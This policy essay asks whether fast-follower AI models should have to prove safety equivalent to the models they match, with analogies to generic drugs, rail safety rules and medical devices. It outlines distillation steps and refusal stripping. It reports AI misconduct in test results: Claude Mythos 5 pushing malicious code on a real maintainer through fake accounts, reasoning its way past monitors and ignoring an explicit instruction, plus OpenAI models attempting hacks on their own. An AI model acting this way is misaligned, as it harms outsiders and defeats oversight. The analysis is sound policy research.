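# Should fast-follower AI models have to show they are as safe as the models they match?

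## Fast-follower models and abbreviated drug approval

A fast-follower model is an AI model that reaches, within months and at much lower cost, capabilities that another developer showed first. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and can now write software, work through scientific problems and break into computer networks. The first developer to reach a new capability usually spends the most on computing and failed experiments, and the leading American developers also spend money on testing for dangers and blocking misuse. A follower can reach much the same capability with little of that safety work. One possible remedy is a rule like the one for generic drugs, whose makers win approval by showing that their product is equivalent to an original that has already passed full trials. The developer of a follower might likewise have to show that its model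 is as safe as the reference model, the one whose capabilities it matches.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known follower. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, in January 2025. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), R1 came 130 days after the first proprietary model to reach its score. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with a much rougher guess of ten times as many for o1.

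### How followers catch up

Followers save some of the cost by training their models later. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so reaching the same ability takes less computing over time. Followers contribute to this progress too. DeepSeek, for instance, devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI doubts that such advances help poor laboratories more than rich ones, since rich laboratories can also adopt them and keep a tenfold lead in computing. That is a good argument about who will lead, but a follower only has to reach a level that another laboratory passed some months ago, and falling costs make that level easier to reach whether or not the leader also benefits.

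Methods also spread because researchers publish papers, gossip and change employers, and outsiders can often reconstruct a technique from what its inventors let slip. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something works helps other developers a good deal, because they can see where to put their effort, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Copying still takes time and money. A new training run may take three months, and Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now usually called Z.ai) spend far more computing on experiments than on the final training of their models. They probably would not do so if they could simply copy a known method.

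The most contested route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is the "teacher" and the other the "student". Going by the account in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and prepares a large number of prompts that call for it.
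2. It sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through the paid interface that the teacher's owner offers to programmers, and stores the answers. If it can, it also collects the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which makes especially good training material. Many American developers hide that reasoning for this very reason.
3. It throws out duplicates and errors, and may use the teacher as the checker.
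4. It trains the student on the pairs that remain. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, training adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so as to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to that answer. Over many pairs, the student comes to answer similar prompts much as the teacher would.
5. It can then set the student harder problems, let it make many attempts, and use the teacher's grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

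Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities for all possible answers, which commercial interfaces seldom reveal in full, but today's version needs only the teacher's text. Distillation is routine. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics distil other people's models for research. The American companies object when a rival distils their models to build a competing product, which breaks their terms of service.

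How much a student model learns from its teacher depends on the skill. DeepSeek-R1 served as teacher to several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a test of competition mathematics, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5%. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but 33.8% in science. Distillation of this kind can work with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing needed for a broad set of capabilities several times over, though probably not tenfold, and by more for a narrow skill. The follower still has work to do, because strong reasoning across many kinds of task seems to require large-scale trial and error by the student itself.

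### The dispute over distillation's share

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and say it made development much faster and reduced spending. They allege, for example, that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

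In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period. The list may refer to later versions of R1 and V3, but it cannot explain how the original R1 caught up.

Chinese officials have given two different answers to American charges of this kind. When a White House memo made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), published two months after the advisory, reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. In the same article, an unnamed US official said Washington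 regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, took much the same view as those two people before the advisory appeared. In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but she thought it unlikely that this was the only or even the main reason they could follow so fast. She argued that Chinese engineers are innovative and that American companies also lose secrets through hacking and insiders.

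The strongest evidence for the agencies' side is the volume of exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that this came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, many times what the Qwen students needed. CNAS adds that it would be a remarkable mistake for skilled firms in a cutthroat market to go to such trouble for nothing. Both points are good reasons to believe that distillation helps, but they don't show how much of the catching up it accounts for.

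CNAS, which wants the US government to act against distillation, acknowledges that nobody can yet measure that share. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Researchers don't have access to the starting model, its private training data or the distilled data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, which could equally be because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese developers put their limited computing into the most useful skills. For now, it is safer to accept Toner's reading that distillation helps substantially but is one of several things that do.

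### How far behind followers are

Most measurements of the lag concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the model's weights became public on November 4. Open-weight models are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for followers, because a developer may keep a follower's weights private.

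The best open-weight model is about three months behind publicly available proprietary models overall. Raschka measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures are probably low, because a leading laboratory may have had an equally strong model for some time before releasing it. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

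In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of one month in the estimated lag means little.

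Distillation may explain part of the difference between three months and six or seven. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters help explain the gap. They block requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill, and a model trained on them would learn general knowledge and programming without the deeper attack techniques. The testers had turned off such filters on the American models to measure their full ability, which widened the gap.

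GLM-5.3 does not fit this account well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model can build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. Even if filters keep an ability out of the distilled data, followers can still acquire it soon afterwards.

The measured lag also depends on the test. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind on short, separate tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack, which requires planning and carrying out dozens of steps in order. *How far behind are open models?*, a broader comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to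 six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. This difference would be expected if developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the questions they can read.

Finally, the two figures describe different followers. Raschka's three-month figure is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public when Barry's comparison came out. In AISI's December tests, that model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That suggests a lag of four or five months in cybersecurity, closer to the overall figure. A regulator comparing a follower with its reference model would therefore have to specify which abilities count before choosing the reference model.

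### The generic drug route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a version of this problem for decades. A company with a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people. These trials normally have three phases. In the first, a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can watch for harm and find a tolerable dose. In the second, a few hundred patients take it to see whether it seems to work. In the third, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison, often a placebo, and researchers compare the outcomes. The company submits all these results in a new drug application, along with details of how it makes the drug and the proposed label. The FDA approves the drug if well-controlled studies show that it works and if its benefits outweigh its risks for the stated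 use. The process takes years, and most candidate drugs fail.

Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a modern drug generally had to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness or find enough in published studies. Few companies thought this was worth the expense. Repeating the trials would also have meant giving some patients a placebo even though earlier trials had already shown that the drug worked. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, created an abbreviated route to approval.

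A generic on this route must have the same active ingredient, strength and form (such as a tablet) as the reference product, which is the original, fully tested drug, and patients must take it in the same way. Its maker must also show that the ingredient reaches the blood at the same rate and to the same extent. In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take one product and then the other, after enough time for the first dose to clear. Researchers draw blood repeatedly to compare the peak concentration and total exposure over time, and the differences must stay within limits set beforehand. The FDA still checks the factory and the label, but the maker does not have to show again that the drug works.

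Three premises make this shortcut sound:

- The reference product has itself proved safe and effective. Equivalence to an untested drug would show only that two unknown things resemble each other.
- The generic copies the cause of the original's effects. The same molecule produces the benefit and most of the harm, so the earlier trials are evidence about the copy too.
- A measurable quantity stands in for the outcome. If the same molecule arrives in the blood equally fast and in the same amount, patients should respond in the same way, and a blood test takes far less time than a clinical trial.

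Abbreviated approval is less suitable when blood levels are a poor guide to a drug's effect. Many skin creams act on the skin itself, so the small amount that enters the blood is hardly any indication of how well they work. For some of these products, the FDA has asked generic makers for the kind of patient trial that abbreviated approval usually spares them.

### What a follower would have to match

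Applying the idea to AI requires specifying what should be equivalent. A model is called a follower because it matches another model's capabilities, meaning what that model can do when someone directs it. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. Safety also depends on two other things, which the indices behind the lag figures were not designed to measure.

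A model's propensities are what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. In 2026 some of OpenAI's models tried, on their own initiative, to hack into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Two models could be equally able to carry out such a hack but differ greatly in how often they try.

Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful use or conduct. Developers train model-level safeguards into the model, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. System-level safeguards are built around the model in the service people use to access it, such as the filters Anthropic uses to block advanced requests about cyberattacks.

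When a model's weights are open, its developer cannot recall copies or monitor or cut off people who run the model on their own machines. Those people can often undo its refusal training with little effort. AISI points out that open weights also let hospitals, companies and researchers keep their data private and adapt the model to their own needs. In practice, a model can match another's capabilities without matching its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, concluded that GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful protection against misuse.

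There are four main positions on what a follower's developer should have to show before release. The first is that the developer should have to show equivalence, meaning that its model is about as safe as the reference model. The second is that every developer, follower or not, should have to make a full safety showing against an absolute standard, meaning a limit on acceptable risk that does not depend on what others have released. The third is that the developer has little to prove, because a follower adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of the models people can already use. The fourth is that there should be no release condition, because it would do more harm than good or could not be enforced.

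## The case for requiring followers to match the reference model's safeguards

The argument for requiring equivalence has four steps:

1. Danger comes with capability. If a follower can do what the reference model can do, people can use it to do the same harm.
2. A developer can copy the capability and leave out the safeguards.
3. Once an unguarded model of equal ability is available, the safeguards on the reference model protect the public less.
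4. Comparing two models costs less than showing from scratch that one of them is safe.

On this view, a regulator should block a follower's release until its developer shows that it is about as safe as the reference model. A limited search found nobody who proposes this rule for AI models by name. The argument combines points from several sources, most of which were written to argue for something else.

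The closest proposal came out of a dispute over American policy. In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the review covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so a follower could avoid it if its weights were open or it trailed the leaders. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models. Leaving them out could help companies trying to catch up, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

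MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued that open models can misbehave just as closed ones can, and called for the same review of both, under which developers would have to reduce risks "to acceptable levels". ARI, an American advocacy group, wants mandatory testing before release and "adequate safeguards" for any dangerous capabilities. Both proposals set an absolute standard and would not require a follower to match a particular model.

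### How well the argument holds up

A model's danger depends most on its capability when someone means to do harm. A model that can write working cyberattacks helps an attacker whichever company made it. But general test scores are a poor guide to this danger. Kimi K3's average score at turning software flaws into attacks was less than half that of the leading American models, so it probably needed less protection against that use. A sensible rule would compare models on each danger separately. Accidental harm depends less on capability. A chatbot doesn't have to be especially capable to give harmful medical advice, and the harm grows with the number of people who use it.

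The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026) is the plainest source for the claim that a model's capabilities can be copied without its safeguards. It concerns "adversarial distillation", which is often covert. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers to coding problems can become a strong programmer while learning, in the Forum's words, "little, if any, of the safety training". The student also doesn't acquire the teacher's filters, because they are separate software.

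The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies whose models others are copying. These companies would gain from rules that slow their rivals, and the Forum's brief contains no test results. The nonprofit SaferAI provides better evidence from its tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was a few months behind its American rivals on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

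That result doesn't show whether distillation was the cause, but the argument for equivalence doesn't depend on it, because a developer that reaches a capability through its own research can also save money by skipping the safeguards. But a careful follower can build good safeguards, so their absence should be tested for rather than presumed.

An unguarded follower weakens the leader's safeguards to the extent that attackers switch to it. Suppose a leader's filters would stop 90 of every 100 attackers. If 60 of those 90 know of an equally capable, unguarded model and can run it, the filters effectively stop only 30. Google DeepMind states in its safety policy that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

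Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine the assumptions behind this reasoning. They wrote about a different question, whether a company may relax its own safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones, but the same assumptions matter here:

- Attackers must know that the unguarded model exists and what it can do. Some will just use the best-known model.
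- They must be able to switch easily. Running an open-weight model can take computing power and technical skill that a closed service doesn't require.
- They must gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

The leader's safeguards keep some of their value even if a follower releases a model without them, and they keep nearly all of it against accidents. A filter that stops bad medical advice, for example, protects the leader's own users whatever other companies release. But the follower can do further damage by giving the leader a reason to weaken its own safeguards, and several companies' safety policies allow for this.

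Comparing the risks of two models should, in principle, be easier than measuring the absolute risk of one. Williams and colleagues explain that absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and have left little evidence to learn from. A tester can run the same dangerous requests through two models and find out which one gives more help without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. In practice, the comparison may be harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and an outsider can't discover all of them by watching how a model behaves. The tester needs access to the reference model and probably to its developer's records as well.

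Of the four steps, only cost favours equivalence over the alternatives. The other three are reasons to require safeguards of followers, but they equally support requiring every developer to show in full that its models are safe. The saving is real only if somebody has already assessed the reference model properly; otherwise, the comparison costs less because that work hasn't been done.

### A duty or a shortcut

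People who suggest treating followers like generic drugs may have either of two rules in mind. One is a duty to show equivalence before releasing the model, which makes release harder. The other is a shortcut that makes release easier by letting a developer that shows equivalence skip part of the full assessment it would otherwise have to complete.

Abbreviated drug approval is a shortcut, and a company that doesn't want to prove equivalence can instead run its own full trials and submit a new drug application. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also has a shortcut, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

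Offering developers a shorter pre-release review gives them an incentive only if the law requires the full review. In a country where review is voluntary, they can already skip all of it. Stopping the release of follower models without safeguards there therefore requires a legal duty to match the reference model's safeguards.

A duty on its own has a different problem. If the law requires no assessment of the reference model, the follower's developer faces a test that the leader never had to pass. The leader could also release a poorly guarded model, which would set a low standard for followers. Drug law avoids this because the original product has to pass full trials before anyone can copy it. The fairest version of the equivalence rule would probably require a full assessment of the first model to reach a dangerous capability, require followers to be as safe, and give them a simpler way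 to show it.

### What would have to match

The developer of a follower might have to match the reference model's test results, its safeguards or its developer's safety process. A developer can match one of these without matching the others.

Test results are the most direct evidence that a follower is as safe as its reference model. A tester can put the same dangerous requests to both models, try the same ways of getting round refusals, and count how often each model gives real help. Developers can use any safety technique that works. But a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and the result depends on which version of the follower is tested. People can strip the refusal training out of some open-weight models in minutes. If the tester compares an altered follower with a closed reference model behind its filters, few open-weight followers of a well-guarded model could pass,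 and the requirement would be close to a ban on releasing them. A follower tested as released could pass and still be much more dangerous once an attacker has altered it.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safety features from closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples), and that this is no reason to leave the features out. That is a fair defence of requiring safeguards on open-weight models, but it doesn't show that those safeguards are equivalent to a closed model's, because distilling a strong model takes far more effort than altering a downloaded one.

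Matching safeguards means comparing the protective measures themselves. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a filter exists, but checking whether it works is harder. Model-level safeguards are no easier to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls the reliability of behavioural training an open question. System-level safeguards also don't constrain people who run an open-weight follower such as GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

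The safety process is what the developer does before and after release. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared company safety policies in *Common Elements* (2025). The parts that recur include thresholds at which a capability calls for new protections, security against theft of the weights, limits on how people can use the model, and conditions for halting a release. A good process can catch problems that a single round of tests would miss. It is also the easiest of the three to imitate on paper, and some of it makes no sense for an open-weight follower, whose developer has no reason to guard weights it gives away.

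Since the purpose is to prevent harm, test results should count most. Inspecting the safeguards and the process can show what the tests can't, such as how quickly a company reacts when users find a way round its filters.

### Generic drugs that need risk controls

Some drugs are dangerous enough that the FDA allows their sale only with controls that go beyond the label. These controls are called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. *Development of a Single, Shared System (SSS) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2020), an FDA staff manual, gives examples of the strictest controls: doctors may need special training to prescribe the drug, patients may need monitoring, and a pharmacist may need proof that a patient can take it safely.

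A generic copy of such a drug is subject to the same requirements. Its maker can share a control system with the maker of the original or set up a separate one. According to the statute on govinfo, a separate system may use "different methods or operational means" if it "achieves the same level of safety". The FDA can require a shared system if it decides that no separate one would be good enough.

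Generic drugs normally go through blood tests to show that the copy does what the original does. For a follower AI model, this corresponds to matching the original's capabilities. When a drug is dangerous, US law also imposes safety controls on the copy as a separate duty, and this is a closer precedent for AI than the blood tests.

These controls also gave original makers a chance to stall competitors. Until December 2019, a generic normally had to share the original maker's system. The FDA could waive this only if the burden of a shared system outweighed its benefits, or if a patent or trade secret stood in the way and the generic's maker had tried and failed to get a licence. In 2018 the FDA drafted guidance to stop companies from abusing the process to delay generics, according to Pink Sheet's *Shared REMS* (2018). Congress then changed the law, and generic makers no longer need a waiver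 to run a separate system, as RAPS's *FDA revises REMS MAPP for new comparable ETASU* explains. The same law made clear that a company doesn't breach its risk controls by supplying samples to a competitor developing a generic.

AI developers could face the same problem. A follower's developer can't show equivalence without access to the reference model, which its competitor controls. If the law also made followers use the leader's filters, the leader could control how much followers pay and how quickly they can release their models. A workable rule would probably have to let followers build their own safeguards and give an independent tester access to both models.

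### At least as good as the existing system

GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), is the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. French law uses a close variant called GAME, which replaces "as good" with "equivalent". Under a 2017 decree, every new metro or tram system, and every modified part of an old one, must be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable systems.

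The duty sets the level of safety required but not the method for showing it. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French agency that oversees these systems, describes three methods: following recognised technical standards, comparing the system with an existing one, or carrying out an explicit risk analysis. Comparison saves the company from repeating safety work that somebody has already done.

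EU rail law reduces the safety work for a company that relies on a reference system. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the company can limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and finding where the new system differs from it. Hazards that the reference already covers count as acceptable. Where the systems differ, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe or add further protections.

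The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions to the new one. STRMTG adds that a French reference system needs at least two years of operation without an accident or near miss that exposed a safety defect. The premise is that the current situation is safe, as van Veen (2014) writes in *Is it safe enough?*, so matching an unsatisfactory system doesn't count.

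An "overall" comparison still limits which improvements can make up for which weaknesses. STRMTG doesn't let a company offset a higher risk of derailment or collision, which can hurt many people at once, with a lower risk of hitting single pedestrians. For AI, a similar limit would stop a developer from offsetting weak protection against biological weapons with better handling of medical questions. The agency also refuses to count the benefit of drawing people away from roads, which are more dangerous, because doing so would lower the safety of future rail systems. Under a similar rule, a follower's developer couldn't claim credit for drawing users away from models with even weaker safeguards.

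These rules support the duty much better than they support the shortcut. Followers appear within months, so a reference model would almost never have two years of good service. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the same principle of French law to automated road vehicles, and it allows a company to establish the safety level through a specific safety study where no comparable system exists. For most followers today, that would mean a full demonstration of safety.

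### Followers that are safe by other means

A follower may be safe without the leader's safeguards. Its developer might, for instance, leave dangerous biology out of the training data, so the model never learns what the leader's filters block. Requiring the same filters would then add cost without making the model safer. American drug law and French rail law both require the same level of safety but leave the method open, and a duty on followers should do the same.

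That flexibility makes the comparison harder. Williams and colleagues note that different techniques can achieve equivalent results, but that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to judge how well even their own safeguards work. A tester can compare two filters by sending both the same requests. If the reference model uses a filter and the follower instead lacks the relevant knowledge, the tester has to estimate how much real help an attacker would get from each model, including after the attacker has tried to teach the follower what it lacks. This reduces the cost savings, though the tester still doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

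The leader's safeguards may also be badly designed, in which case copying them would spread their faults. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* gives the example of a July breach at Hugging Face. The company reported that an AI agent had broken in and that commercial models from the leading developers blocked the company's analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. GLM-5.2, running on local machines, finished the analysis in hours.

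A rule that only counted refusals would have rewarded the models that hindered the victim, Hugging Face. But the willingness to help that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would also make it useful to an attacker, so the example doesn't prove that the model is safe. A better test would measure how much a model helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and would require only that the follower give attackers no more help than the reference model does.

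## The case for a full safety showing by every developer

A generic drug relies on the full trials of the original drug, but a follower relies on whatever anyone has established about its reference model's safety, which may be very little. Even the pre-release review that the White House was preparing in August 2026 was voluntary, so a leading American model could be released without any federal agency having found it safe.

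If the reference model is dangerous, a follower can be equally dangerous and still pass. Supporters of a full safety showing would therefore hold every developer to an absolute standard, such as a limit on how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon or how often it attacks outsiders while carrying out a task. The leader and the follower would have to meet the same limit, so the follower would lose most of the savings from abbreviated approval.

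### What a full showing would involve

An early version of this case appears in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The institute drew on interviews with 20 experts to assess how far the FDA's methods would suit general-purpose AI models. It recommended that regulators require approval before such models are sold, require outside audits and put the burden of proof on developers.

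*Certified Safe* (2024) fills in the procedure. Its main pattern is the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design. A new federal agency would oversee any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The work has five stages, and the agency controls the passage from one to the next:

1. *Ideation.* The developer discusses its design with the agency and reports how much computing it plans to use.
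2. *Before training.* The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are good enough for a model of that ability.
3. *Training.* While the agency monitors the training, it writes a list of requirements for release, which the scheme calls the certification basis. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.
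4. *Compliance.* The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the agency sets the conditions under which the developer may release it.
5. *After release.* The developer maintains the required safeguards, and the agency can order a recall.

The process starts before training because a thief can steal a finished model before it is released. Developers also have a reason to predict a model's abilities accurately. A developer that overestimates them pays for protection it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them may have to pause training.

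The certification basis sets an absolute standard because it does not refer to any competitor's model. A follower might still be certified faster than a leader, because the agency would examine new or unusual features more closely, as the FAA does with aircraft. A familiar design should therefore need less scrutiny, though it would have to meet the same requirements.

Many followers would never enter the process, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of a computing threshold among its major difficulties, and shows how fast the problem grows by citing a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters that outperforms the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The agency could make exceptions to the threshold for smaller models with unusual designs or projected abilities.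 A rule meant for every developer would probably work better if dangerous capability triggered it, but then somebody would have to test each model before deciding whether the full process applies to it.

The scheme took its threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The proposals by MacCarthy and ARI apply to a model's release and would not require permission to train it.

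### Claude Mythos 5 as a reference model

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 would be a natural reference model for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched it in AISI's cybersecurity tests. But AISI has found serious faults in Mythos 5's behavior.

In July 2026, UK AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It left their internet access open and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts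 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's set-up contributed to the model's misbehaviour. The task was hard, nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

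In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI looked for the cause. They rebuilt the situation without internet access, paused the model as it was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary it used to keep track of its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 in place. Yet when the researchers asked it separately whether the attack would harm a real person, it usually said yes. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

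The model often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found was a reason to carry on with the task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead people or programs that monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

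They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. If a regulator used this test and allowed a follower to be two percentage points worse than its reference model, a follower that tried this in 62% of runs would pass if the reference model was Mythos 5. It would fail if the reference was Mythos 5.1, a later version that tried it in only 0.3%.

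These percentages don't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use. The researchers built the scenarios around one kind of misconduct and kept the filters off, and UK AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The example still shows a weakness in the equivalence rule, which was supposed to spare the regulator from judging which models are safe enough. The regulator has to make that judgement anyway to avoid choosing a bad reference model.

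### Medical devices cleared by comparison

For half a century, American regulators have approved some products by comparing them to others that nobody had fully tested. Most medical devices in the United States reach the market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, counted more than 48,000 devices that the FDA cleared this way between 2008 and 2023.

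The maker of a new medical device has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the maker must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests often provide that evidence, without a trial in patients. The alternative is premarket approval, which is meant for the riskiest class of device and requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

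Congress created this system in 1976 and let the thousands of devices already on sale stay on the market. Makers of later devices could use these older devices as predicates, even though the FDA had never reviewed them. A device cleared this way could then serve as a predicate itself.

Surgical mesh, which supports weak tissue, shows how large such a family of devices can grow. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 later devices back to Mersilene Mesh, a product from before 1976. Eleven meshes, including Mersilene, have more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public records contain no clinical data for any of the eleven. They may still have been tested, since the agency may hold evidence it hasn't published, but patients and surgeons can't find out what evidence supports the long chain of comparisons.

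Some devices in the riskiest class also took the shorter route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, cites a government audit that found the FDA cleared 228 such devices under section 510(k) from 2003 to 2007. The auditors concluded that the FDA should either move these devices to a lower class or require full approval.

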